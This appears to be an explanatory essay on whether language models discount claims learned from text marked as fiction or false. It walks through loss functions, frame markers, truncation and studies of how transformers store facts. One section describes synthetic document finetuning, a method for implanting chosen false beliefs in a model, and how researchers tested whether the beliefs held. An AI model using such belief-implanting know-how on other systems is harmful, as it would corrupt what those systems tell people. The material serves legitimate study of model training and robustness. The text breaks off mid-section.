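# Why next-token prediction may not discount what a model learned from text marked as fiction or false

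## How a model learns claims from text, and what a frame is

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Developers make one by running a neural network over an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to the words that actually follow. Much of that writing is not presented as true, including novels, accounts of what other people wrongly believed, and pages that open with a warning that their contents are made up. Human readers usually take such signals into account, and language models can too when the text is in their input. But after training on the text, they may state its contents as fact. One proposed explanation is that the training procedure itself causes this.

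### Learning by prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" to illustrate how a model learns facts. A network that learns to complete it with "Virginia Woolf" has learned a fact about literature, though nobody set out to teach it one. A model also answers questions by predicting the next word, without looking anything up in a separate table of facts. After the text "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", a good model gives high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" to "Darwin".

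The training procedure scores each prediction with the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ to w_T, and a model with weights θ, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σᵢ log p_θ(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁).

Cross-entropy compares two probability distributions. In next-token prediction, one of them puts all its weight on the token that came next, so the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Suppose that, after the first three words of the false sentence "Roman concrete absorbs methane", the model gives "methane" a probability of 0.02. That token then adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only about 0.7. The loss measures how well the model predicted "methane" in this document, not whether Roman concrete absorbs methane.

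Training lowers the loss by nudging the weights. For a single token, *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) gives the step as

θ_new − θ_old = η ∇_θ log π_θ(y | s),

where s is the preceding text, y the token that followed it, π the model's distribution over next tokens, and η the size of the step. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the log-probability of y rises fastest. The same weights compute every prediction the model makes, so a step on one pair of context and token also shifts the model's confidence in other tokens after other contexts. A step on the concrete sentence may therefore change the answer to "How does Roman concrete repair its cracks?", a question that appears nowhere in the training text.

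### In the prompt and in the weights

A user can also give a model a claim in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. As Jurafsky and Martin stress, this changes only the context and the network's momentary activations, not the weights. The effect ends with the conversation. A claim learned in training is stored in the weights and carries over into every later conversation, but the document it came from does not. If that document opened with a warning, the warning is also missing from the prompt, so it can affect the model's answer only through whatever trace it left in the weights.

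Putting a text in a model's prompt and training the model on it do not give equivalent results. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) notes that models often generalise well from a single example in the prompt and draw inferences from it that ordinary finetuning (further training of a finished model) does not produce. Side effects differ too. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) used 1,320 outlandish passages to test for priming, in which a passage makes its own keyword more likely in other sentences. The keyword's probability before the model saw the passage predicted priming much less well when the passage was in the prompt than when the model was trained on it.

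A model can also store a claim in its weights and fail to recall it when asked in a different form, which counts against any simple picture of facts entering a common store. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, used the next-token loss to write facts into models that take gradient steps on text as they process it. The models recalled 30% of the facts under chat prompting, against 80% when the facts were in the context, and Saka concludes that the procedure stored "the training format rather than the fact". The procedure did more than add facts, since it also lowered the models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, by 36 to 38 points.

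### Frames and their markers

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, the philosopher John Searle (1975) argues that the conventions of fiction suspend the rules connecting sentences to the world but leave the meanings of the words unchanged. He compares a *New York Times* report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young lieutenant potters in a Dublin garden in April 1916. The reporter makes assertions, so she commits herself to their truth and to believing them, and readers may ask for her evidence. Murdoch takes on none of these commitments, although her words have their ordinary meanings.

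"Frame" will mean any convention that suspends assertion, which takes in pretence, quotation and declared falsehood as well as fiction. A frame marker is the wording or tag in a text that signals the frame. Three cases show how much markers vary:

- In Murdoch's novel the marker may be no more than the words "a novel" on the title page, hundreds of pages from the sentence in question, and a copy of one chapter may lack it.
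- A history of chemistry says that according to Georg Stahl, burning bodies give off phlogiston. The historian asserts that Stahl held the view and does not assert the view. The marker, "according to Stahl", sits right beside the claim, but the next page may go on about phlogiston without repeating it.
- A document carries the heading "this is false" and then describes, in the tone of an encyclopedia, how Roman concrete absorbs methane. Its author has gone beyond withholding assertion and has denied the content outright.

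These frames call for different reactions. A heading that reads "this is false" is a reason to believe the opposite of the text under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains that the same is not true of a novel, because fiction is not the same as falsehood. An error in a physics textbook does not make the book fiction, and a work of fiction could turn out to be entirely true. Historical novels depend on getting much of their setting right, so a reader who rejected everything in them would lose a good deal of accurate history. "Discounting" a framed text therefore cannot always mean treating its content as false. Sometimes it only means not believing a claim just because it appears in the text.

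Not every frame has a marker. Searle holds that no property of a text identifies it as fiction, because that depends on the author's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records an objection to this appeal to intention, which is that people also pretend to assert things in mimicry and irony. It also describes Kendall Walton's alternative, on which a work is fiction if its function is to serve as a prop in a game of make-believe. But it also says, as Searle does, that style and syntax don't identify fiction, since writers of fiction and nonfiction can mimic any feature of each other's work. A next-token predictor has only the text, so when the marker is missing, it can at most guess the frame from indirect cues. A failure to discount would be unsurprising in that case, and is more interesting when the marker is plainly there.

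For those cases it helps to distinguish framed prompts, which contain the marker, from unframed prompts, which do not. Removing the marker can change whether a sentence is true, as the encyclopedia's example shows. "In the Holmes stories, Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" is true. Without the first four words, the rest of the sentence is unchanged, but it is not true if read as a statement about detectives who have actually lived.

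Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, placed an explicit warning at the top of training documents that their content was false. Models asked to judge such documents easily identified the warning, but models trained on them still stated the claims as fact when answering unframed questions, unless the claims were wildly implausible.

### Implanting a claim on purpose

That experiment used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated documents that present a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model then proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), generates ideas for specific documents of each type, and writes and revises them. Each document is about 500 tokens long. In the main experiments,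 the researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same kind of loss as in its original training.

They also put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document and excluded it from the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the finetuned model tended to bring up the implanted subject in mostly unrelated conversations. They suggest that the tag teaches the model to volunteer the subject only after the tag appears. Its answers to direct questions changed much less. So a cue at the top of a document can affect when a model raises a topic, while the model still states the claim when asked.

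The team implanted 24 false claims and sorted them by plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, and some concerned earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the methane-absorbing concrete. The team called the last group egregious, and it included the claims that gravity follows an inverse cube law and that bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The model usually came to agree with a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Most false statements on the web appear far less often than that, so results from this method may not carry over to a claim that appears only a handful of times in a model's training data.

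The method is also used outside experiments on false facts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on synthetic documents about the specification of how the models should behave, and find that this affects what they learn from later alignment training.

### Testing for belief

The obvious way to test whether a model believes an implanted claim is to ask it. When the questions are open-ended, a second language model classifies each answer by whether it better fits a description of the true state of affairs or of the false one. The belief rate is the share of answers that are consistent with the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues discard ambiguous answers before they compute it. If 40 answers fit the claim, 10 fit the truth and 50 fit neither, the belief rate is therefore 80%, even though fewer than half of all the answers fit the claim.

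A model might repeat a claim without using it, so other tests check for the claim indirectly. A model trained on the 450°F claim may have to write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. On questions about a claim's direct consequences, the judge counts an answer that never mentions the false details as consistent with the truth, but on numerical estimates, the judge marks such an answer as ambiguous and it is excluded. Belief rates from different tests are therefore not directly comparable.

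The researchers also test whether the model keeps the claim under pressure. They tell it that someone has just finetuned it on a falsehood and that it should answer from first principles, ask it to find the errors in a passage that states the claim, or have another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models given only a persuasive system prompt applied the claim in their work but often gave it up when challenged, while finetuned models mostly kept it unless it was egregious. Even so, what a model "believes" can depend on the form of the question. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, then correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

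A probe is a simple classifier that uses a network's internal activations to sort statements into true and false. When the researchers trained one on ordinary facts, it labelled most implanted claims as true, but it did the same for claims that appeared only in a system prompt, so passing this test shows little. A stricter probe, trained on examples that included other implanted facts, both true and false, identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers warn against interpreting a successful detection as disbelief, because synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have been responding to that difference.

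"Belief" here means a tendency to answer, reason and act in line with a claim across many unframed prompts. Some evidence supports using the word this way. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening patients for kidney disease. They used some of a model's responses to estimate its degree of belief about each case, as a single number, and then used that number to predict the other responses. The predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. The models were judging information in the prompt, not claims implanted by training, so the study supports using the word "belief" more than it supports any particular finding about implanted facts. It also does not settle whether belief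 is more than this kind of predictability, or whether the believer is the underlying model, one conversation with it, or a character it is playing.

### The explanation in three premises

The explanation under examination says that a model repeats framed claims for the following reasons.

1. **The loss constrains only framed predictions.** If every document that contains the claim also contains the marker, the loss measures how well the model predicts the claim with the marker in view. It does not measure what the model would say without it.
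2. **Storage largely ignores the frame.** The weight changes that make the claim likelier after the marker mostly link the subject to the claim ("Roman concrete" to "methane"), and the marker plays little part in the link.
3. **Unframed questions read the same store.** A question that mentions the subject without the marker sets off the same link, and the claim comes out as the answer.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, but only when its condition holds. It is weaker if the training data include contrast documents, meaning texts without the marker that answer the same question differently, because the loss then covers unframed predictions too. The other two premises are empirical claims about networks, and either could be false even if the other premises are true. A network might store the claim together with its frame, as something stated in a document marked false. Or it might store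 the bare claim but not produce it when answering a question in another format. Saka's recall figures look roughly like this second case.

The explanation does not depend on whether a model registers the marker during training. Slocum and colleagues leave open two possibilities. Models may not use their ability to spot a false document while training on it, or they may use it and absorb the claim anyway. Under this explanation, the outcome is the same in both cases, because recognising the marker lowers the loss only to the extent that it helps predict the words that follow.

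## What the training loss asks for, and what it leaves open

How much premise 1 establishes depends on how many contrast documents the training data contain, and a corpus small enough to count makes the dependence exact. Suppose every text in it answers the question of how Roman concrete repairs its cracks. The framed texts open with "the following is false" and then give answer A, the methane story. The unframed texts have no such opening and give answer B, the correct account. Let m be the probability that the model gives to A after the marker, u the probability that it gives to A without the marker, and n_F and n_U the numbers of framed and unframed texts. If A and B are the only possible answers, and leaving every other token aside, the average loss per document is

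L = [n_F · (−ln m) + n_U · (−ln(1 − u))] / (n_F + n_U).

The framed texts enter only through m and the unframed texts only through u, so loss on framed documents constrains p(claim | frame) but does not directly constrain p(claim | no frame). A model could learn the framed texts perfectly, so that m = 1, and still give A a probability of 0.9 without the marker. Each unframed text would then add −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, to the loss (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). With one unframed text for every 100 framed ones, the average loss would be 2.30/101, or about 0.023 nats per document. With no unframed texts, the loss would be zero whether u was 0.9, 0.5 or 0, although training on framed texts may still change u through the shared weights.

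A loss of 0.023 nats, spread over a document of 500 tokens, is less than 0.00005 nats per token, which is easy to miss. But the average understates what a contrast document does to the weights. If z is the log-odds of A without the marker, the slope of −ln(1 − u) with respect to z is u, so a contrast document pushes against the wrong answer with a strength of 0.9, where the maximum is 1. A framed text that the model already predicts perfectly exerts no push. A network that can tell the two cases apart should therefore eventually bring u close to zero, even if only one document in a hundred is a contrast document. Rarity mainly affects how long this takes, though the training run may end before it happens.

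Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use a trained network to show that what a model does with some prompts may not affect its loss. They trained a small transformer (the usual architecture of language models) on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. No a ever follows a b in such data, so a prompt such as "abaa" never occurs, and the loss is the same whatever the model does with it. The model still completed these impossible prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. The researchers then trained two more versions, adding helpful examples for one and misleading examples for the other. Both reached the same test loss as the original, but their success rates on the impossible prompts differed widely.

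The training loss doesn't determine how a model answers an unframed question about a subject that occurs only in framed texts, just as it didn't determine the answer for "abaa". It permits the model to repeat the framed claim when the marker is gone, give answer B, or express ignorance. This supports premise 1, but someone could accept that premise and still expect no leakage. The 43.7% came from inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to settle on some solutions rather than others when the data permit several. Premises 2 and 3 are therefore needed to explain why networks settle on the leaky solution.

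Because few real prompts have a probability of exactly zero, Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version for very rare prompts. In a particular mathematical model of text, they show that a predictor can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution, measured by average extra loss, and still be unable to learn a task from examples in its prompt. The toy corpus has the same structure. A model that answers the unframed question wrongly nine times in ten has an average loss only 0.023 nats per document higher than a perfect model's.

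### Contrast documents in practice

Finetuning can leave contrast documents out of the loss even when the original training data had plenty of them. Slocum and colleagues mixed web pages in with their synthetic documents, but few of those pages can have discussed Roman concrete. What the model had learned about the subject earlier was stored only in its weights, and hardly anything in the finetuning loss penalized the model for losing it.

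In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.6 billion parameters on web pages marked with the site's address at the top, which they excluded from the loss. A model that saw only marked pages averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests without addresses, against 55.7 for a model trained on ordinary pages. Leaving 10% of the pages unmarked was enough to raise the average to 56.4, and saving those pages for the last tenth of training raised it to 56.7. The unmarked pages did not contradict the marked ones, so they resemble contrast documents only in covering the case where the marker is missing. The first model's low score is also evidence against leakage, since some of what it learned from marked pages apparently did not carry over to tests without the marker. However, multiple-choice scores do not show whether the model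 had trouble recalling facts or trouble with the unfamiliar format.

A marker placed before finetuning texts had a different effect in an experiment by Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*. If every text x in a corpus has a property c, such as being medical, then

log p(x) = log p(x | c) + log p(c),

and a model can lower its loss either by learning what medical texts contain or by coming to expect medical texts everywhere. Supplying c in the prompt removes the second option. The researchers finetuned LLaMA-2, an older Llama model, on medical textbooks, with the sentence "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook" before each text and outside the loss. As the equation predicts, the model's general expectation of medical topics barely changed. Its knowledge improved as much as usual, although the tests left the sentence out. After 13 textbooks in succession,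 the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.5% on questions about them, against 60.3% after ordinary finetuning and 53.5% before any. With a random string of characters in place of the sentence it scored 60.1%.

The model's tendency to raise the subject became tied to the marker, but the model could still use the facts without it, much as Slocum and colleagues found with their tag. The result may differ from that of Gao and colleagues because LLaMA-2 had already learned to handle unmarked text before it was trained on the marker, while Gao and colleagues' models had not. However, neither a web address nor the words "medical textbook" gives a reader any reason to disbelieve what follows. These experiments show that a model can use what it learned from marked text when the marker is absent, but they leave open whether this would also happen with a marker that labels the text as fiction or false.

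### Why an ideal predictor would discount

The toy corpus contains one question, so a model has no other evidence about how marked and unmarked texts differ. A real corpus contains millions of novels, news reports and textbooks. A good predictor could learn from them that fiction and fact are different kinds of source, estimate which kind it is reading, and answer accordingly even on a subject that it has met in only one of them. If q is a question with its surrounding text, a an answer and f a frame, the rules of probability give

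p(a | q) = Σ_f p(f | q) · p(a | q, f).

Each frame's answer is weighted by the frame's probability. Suppose that in a factual conversation the probability of fiction is 0.02, and that fictional texts give the framed claim 95% of the time and factual texts 1% of the time. The claim's probability is then 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03. The model may therefore have learned the fictional answer perfectly and still give it only about 3% of the time in this conversation.

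The formula holds for any distribution of text, but whether a trained network comes close to it is an empirical question. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same mixture, with "concepts" in place of frames, to explain how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In their model of text, each document has a hidden concept that governs it throughout, such as the conventions that set the order of name, nationality and occupation in a short biography. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the words so far. They prove that as the examples in a prompt accumulate, the weight p(concept | prompt) concentrates on the right concept, if that concept is distinct enough from the others. Small networks trained on artificial data of this kind did learn from examples in the prompt. *Belief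 Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models used in practice.

Frames are a natural candidate for such hidden variables. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that models infer properties of a text's likely author and that these inferences shape what they write next. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) applies this idea to truth. It hypothesizes that models infer from context whether the text they are continuing comes from a truthful or an untruthful kind of writer. As evidence, it reports that probes can predict from a model's activations whether its response will be truthful. If the hypothesis is right, an ordinary factual question should lead the model to answer as a truthful writer would, and claims from texts marked as false should remain associated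 with the untruthful kind.

The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly, and it concerns prompts with many examples, whereas an unframed question is often one short sentence. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that models can fail to infer the source of a short prompt, and that training with markers can cause this failure. They generated texts from 32 artificial grammars, each fixed by five either-or choices, and trained small transformers on them. In some runs, half of the texts began with labels that revealed some or all of the choices. They then had the models continue unlabelled openings. After a five-token opening, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical text 81% of the time. The rate was 7% for models trained with three labels and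 zero for models trained with all five. With 25-token openings, every model's rate was between 82% and 88%.

Higuchi and colleagues explain the gap with the mixture formula. A label identifies the grammar in force, so a model trained on labelled texts gets less practice at working out p(f | q) from the text alone. The average loss on unlabelled text was practically identical across all these models, so this is another case where models with equal loss behaved differently. An artificial grammar is very different from a novel, and a short factual question in English carries more clues to its frame than five arbitrary symbols do. Still, the result undermines the assumption that marking frames more clearly in a corpus makes a model better at recognising unmarked ones.

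### When the subject itself signals fiction

Even when applied perfectly, the formula sometimes favours the fictional answer. Suppose a model has read about an island called Velmora only in a series of novels, and a user asks for its capital in the middle of a factual conversation. By Bayes' rule, p(f | q) is proportional to p(f) · p(q | f), so the frame's probability depends on how often texts of that kind contain such a question. The probability of fiction before the question arrives is still 0.02, or odds of 1 to 49. If one fictional text in a million mentions Velmora and one factual text in ten billion does, the name multiplies those odds by 10,000, to about 200 to 1. Fiction now has a probability above 0.99, so the formula favours the capital from the novels.

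So a model could answer an unframed question with a claim from framed text for a different reason from the one in the three premises. It may have stored the frame along with the claim, classified the topic as fictional, and answered within the fiction, as a person might when asked where Sherlock Holmes lived. Under premise 2, by contrast, the stored link barely includes the frame. The model answers "Velmora's capital is Oster" in both cases, so a benchmark that counts such answers as false beliefs would not distinguish between them.

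Further questions can separate a model that has inferred the fictional frame from one that has stored the bare claim. A model that has inferred the frame should say no when a user asks "Is Velmora real?", and should decline to book a flight there. It should also change its first answer if the user specifies that only places on a current map count, because that makes the fictional frame less probable. A model that has stored the bare claim should treat the island as real throughout. But a "no" to the question about reality doesn't establish that the model inferred the frame. The model might say no because the name sounds invented, or because people mostly ask whether something is real when it isn't. It might also have stored the claim and the frame separately, so that it says no when asked but the frame doesn't affect its other answers. A fair comparison needs a second invented island with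 an equally odd name, introduced through documents that present it as fact. If the model calls both islands real, or both unreal, its answers do not depend on the frame.

Inference from the topic poorly explains most of what Slocum and colleagues saw. Roman concrete and the law of gravity appear in many sincere texts, so mentioning them does not suggest a fictional or false source. The claims about events after the model's training cutoff are a less clear case, because the model had seen only synthetic documents about those events.

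### Distance, order and truncation

So far the marker has been something a model either sees or does not. In training, even a marker that is present may do little to shape what the model learns. One reason is distance. The mutual information between two variables, in the definition that *L²M* (2025) uses, is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H is entropy, the average loss of an ideal predictor. For a marker F, the next word W and the nearby text C, the quantity that matters is the conditional version,

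I(F; W | C) = H(W | C) − H(W | C, F).

This is how much seeing the marker lowers an ideal predictor's average loss per word when the predictor can already see the nearby text. It is also the most that using the marker can lower a network's loss.

Using the marker lowers the loss more early in a document than later. At the first mention of methane, a heading that reads "this is false" might triple the word's probability from 0.02 to 0.06, because it makes strange claims more likely. That lowers the loss by ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. By the tenth mention, the preceding paragraphs have made "methane" nearly certain. If the heading raises its probability from 0.98 to 0.985, the loss falls by about 0.005 nats. Most of the training on the claim then takes place at positions where ignoring the marker barely raises the loss.

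Studies of real text find that distant context matters for few words, though they differ on how few. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) found that text more than 2,000 tokens back improved predictions for only a small set of tokens, such as those a model could copy from it. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that 1.42% of tokens in long government reports were easy to predict with the full text but much harder with only the last 4,096 tokens. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) adds that models are trained on relatively few long sequences, which may bias them towards predictions based on nearby text.

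However, *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that predictions keep improving with up to 32,000 tokens of context and that many tokens benefit. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds that the loss in many cases keeps falling as context grows to at least 10,000 characters, and infers that characters that far apart share a small but significant amount of information. Distant text therefore helps prediction. But these results measure the effect of all the distant text together, including names, plot and vocabulary, so they don't show how much a frame marker of a few words contributes.

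I(F; W | C) can also be low for two reasons, which have opposite consequences. In a novel, the title page adds little because the dialogue and narration on every page already indicate fiction. A model trained on such pages has plenty of cues to associate with the claims in them. In a false document written like an encyclopedia, a heading that marks it as false adds little because the next word would be much the same in a true encyclopedia, and the nearby text suggests the wrong frame. Distance should therefore weaken the effect of a disclaimer above sober prose more than that of the words "a novel" on a title page.

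Order also matters, because each prediction draws only on earlier tokens. The loss on a claim at the start of a document is the same whether or not the document ends with a retraction. A newspaper hoax retracted in its last line therefore trains a model on the hoax as thoroughly as one that is never retracted. The loss also rewards predicting the retraction after the story, which may help if a user repeats the hoax and asks about it, but it doesn't reward giving the hoax itself a lower probability. Training on the document a second time doesn't change this. The weights may by then carry some trace of the retraction, but the loss still rewards predicting the hoax.

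Data preparation can also separate a marker from the text it labels. Models train on windows of fixed length, which developers have commonly filled by joining documents end to end and cutting the result at regular intervals. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this separates statements from the context they depend on. In one of its examples, a summary says that an earthquake struck on Monday morning, but the report that gave the day is in the previous window. A model trained on the second window learns to produce details that the context doesn't support.

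They analyse the effect with a simple random process. The first symbol is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and each later symbol copies the first with probability p and otherwise takes the opposite value. A model trained on whole sequences learns to rely on the first symbol most, but a model trained on sequences without their first symbol never learns this. If p = 0.9, the first model expects the second symbol to match the first with probability 0.9. The other model treats the first symbol as one more unreliable copy, so it expects a match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Similarly, a model trained on many documents without their openings may give too little weight to a frame in the opening, even when it is there. The harm fades as the sequence grows, and does so faster when p is high, which corresponds to a text that keeps repeating its marker.

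For the toy corpus, truncation is worse than having no contrast documents. Suppose that cutting strips the marker from 10 of the 100 framed texts. The corpus then has 10 unmarked texts that give answer A and one that gives answer B, so the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 10/11, or 0.91, without the marker. The model that leaked at 0.9 now nearly minimizes the loss. Premise 1 no longer holds, because the loss constrains unframed predictions towards the false answer.

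How often a passage is separated from its opening depends on the document's length. Ding and colleagues proposed Best-fit Packing, which fits whole documents into windows and cuts only those longer than a window. In their tests it reduced one kind of unsupported statement by up to 58.3%. Some recent models use it, including the one in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), with windows of 8,192 tokens. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists three ways to handle documents that are too long for a window: splitting them, covering them with overlapping windows, or dropping them. Only dropping them avoids passages without their opening. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting long documents into pieces and deliberately scattering the pieces, which made training smoother.

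Most training still uses short windows. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), models process over 95% of their original training tokens in windows of 8,192 tokens or fewer, and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in windows of 4,096. A novel of 130,000 tokens fills about 16 windows of 8,192, and 15 of them lack the title page. Truncation is therefore a plausible source of unmarked fictional claims from novels, although the prose style may still show that the text is fiction.

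It cannot account for the warnings that failed in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues. Those documents were short and opened with the warning, so the warning was normally in the model's context when it learned the claim. To explain why the claim came out without the warning, we have to look at what the weight updates stored.

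## How facts are stored, and how an update made under a frame spreads

Premise 2 is that the stored link between a subject and a claim barely includes the marker. Its plausibility depends on how a transformer stores facts. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called a state, for each token in a text and passes it through a stack of layers that each add to it. One part of a layer, attention, brings in information from the states of earlier tokens. The other part, the feed-forward layer, works on each state separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and most accounts of factual storage start with them.

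### Feed-forward layers as key-value memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V,

where x is the token's state, K and V are weight matrices, and f is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The better the state matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to the state, which makes some next words likelier than others. This is what "key-value memory" means: an internal state triggers a stored output.

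To see what triggers the keys, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 sentence openings that triggered each key most strongly, and found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a text ending in "substitutes", and keys in the upper layers to topics, such as television shows. A single key rarely determines a prediction. A typical input triggers hundreds of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value.

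Since a state can carry information about everything before it, a key could in principle respond to "Roman concrete, in a text marked false". However, when the researchers removed one word from a triggering text, removing the last word changed the key's response more than removing the first. They tested only single sentences, not text with a heading several paragraphs back, but the result suggests that words close to the prediction affect the key's response more.

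### Recall in three stages

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how a model gets from "Beats Music is owned by" to "Apple". They took about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 (in its version with 1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly, and as many for the larger GPT-J, then disabled parts of the computation to see what the models lost. They describe three stages:

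1. **Enrich the subject.** Early feed-forward layers add many related attributes to the state at the last token of the subject's name. For "Iron Man", these include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 cut the share of related words that the researchers could read from this state by about 88%. Switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
2. **Pass on the relation.** Information from the other words, here "is owned by", moves to the last token of the prompt. Blocking this lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%.
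3. **Extract the attribute.** In later layers, the last token attends to the enriched subject and picks out the attribute that the relation calls for. Blocking its access to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the facts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 already had the final answer as its top word at this point.

Other researchers explain recall differently. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied models from GPT-2 to Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. In their account, attention moves the subject itself ("France") to the end of the prompt, and a late feed-forward layer turns it into the answer ("Paris"). *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as a sum of separate contributions. Some attention heads respond to the relation and hardly at all to the subject, so a question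 about a capital makes many capitals more likely at once.

In all three accounts, the subject's name and the relation together select the answer. An unframed question contains both, which makes premise 3 plausible. The accounts also allow a marker to act in two places. It could alter the subject's state, because attention mixes earlier text into that state before and during enrichment. Or it could leave the subject's state alone and act at the end of the prompt, changing which attribute the model extracts. In the second case, the stored link contains no information about the frame, and the marker works only while it is in the prompt.

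### Causal tracing and its critics

The best-known attempt to locate stored facts is causal tracing, described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on each fact. In the first run, the model read a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and they saved all its internal states. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one saved state to see how much of the lost probability came back.

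Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the contribution of the feed-forward layers at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall a fact as the model reads the end of the subject's name.

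They then tried to write new facts into one of these layers with a method called ROME, which treats a weight matrix W as a linear memory. ROME picks a key k* for the subject and a value v* for the new answer, then changes W so that Wk* = v* while disturbing other stored key-value pairs as little as possible. On a standard test, the edited models gave the new answer to 99.8% of the prompts used for the edits.

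Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, dispute what this success shows. If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, edits to that layer should work best. For 652 facts in GPT-J, they compared the tracing result at each layer with how well edits there worked. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME could overwrite a fact by editing a layer where tracing had found little sign of it. They argue that tracing shows where information travels while the model runs, which is not necessarily where changing the weights would alter the answer.

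*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many factual traces lack the pattern that Meng and colleagues describe, and that ROME's edits often fail to carry over to synonyms or to the same fact stated in reverse. It argues that the edits change patterns of words more than knowledge.

The criticism weakens any version of the explanation that requires claims to be stored in one known place. Premise 2 doesn't require that, because it concerns which inputs elicit a claim. The subject alone could elicit a claim spread over thirty layers just as well as one stored in a single layer.

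### Is there room for both answers?

A network might leak because it lacks the capacity to keep a framed and an unframed answer apart. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give reason to doubt this. They study a memory that stores facts by adding up outer products,

W = Σₓ u_{f(x)} eₓᵀ,

where eₓ is the vector for an input x and u_{f(x)} the vector for its answer. Multiplying W by eₓ returns the right answer plus some interference from the other facts. If the input vectors were all at right angles, a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns could hold only 1,000 facts. With random vectors, which are nearly at right angles, the interference stays small enough for the number of facts to grow with the number of parameters, here a million, apart from logarithmic factors. A single step of gradient descent on a simple loss is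 enough to build such a memory.

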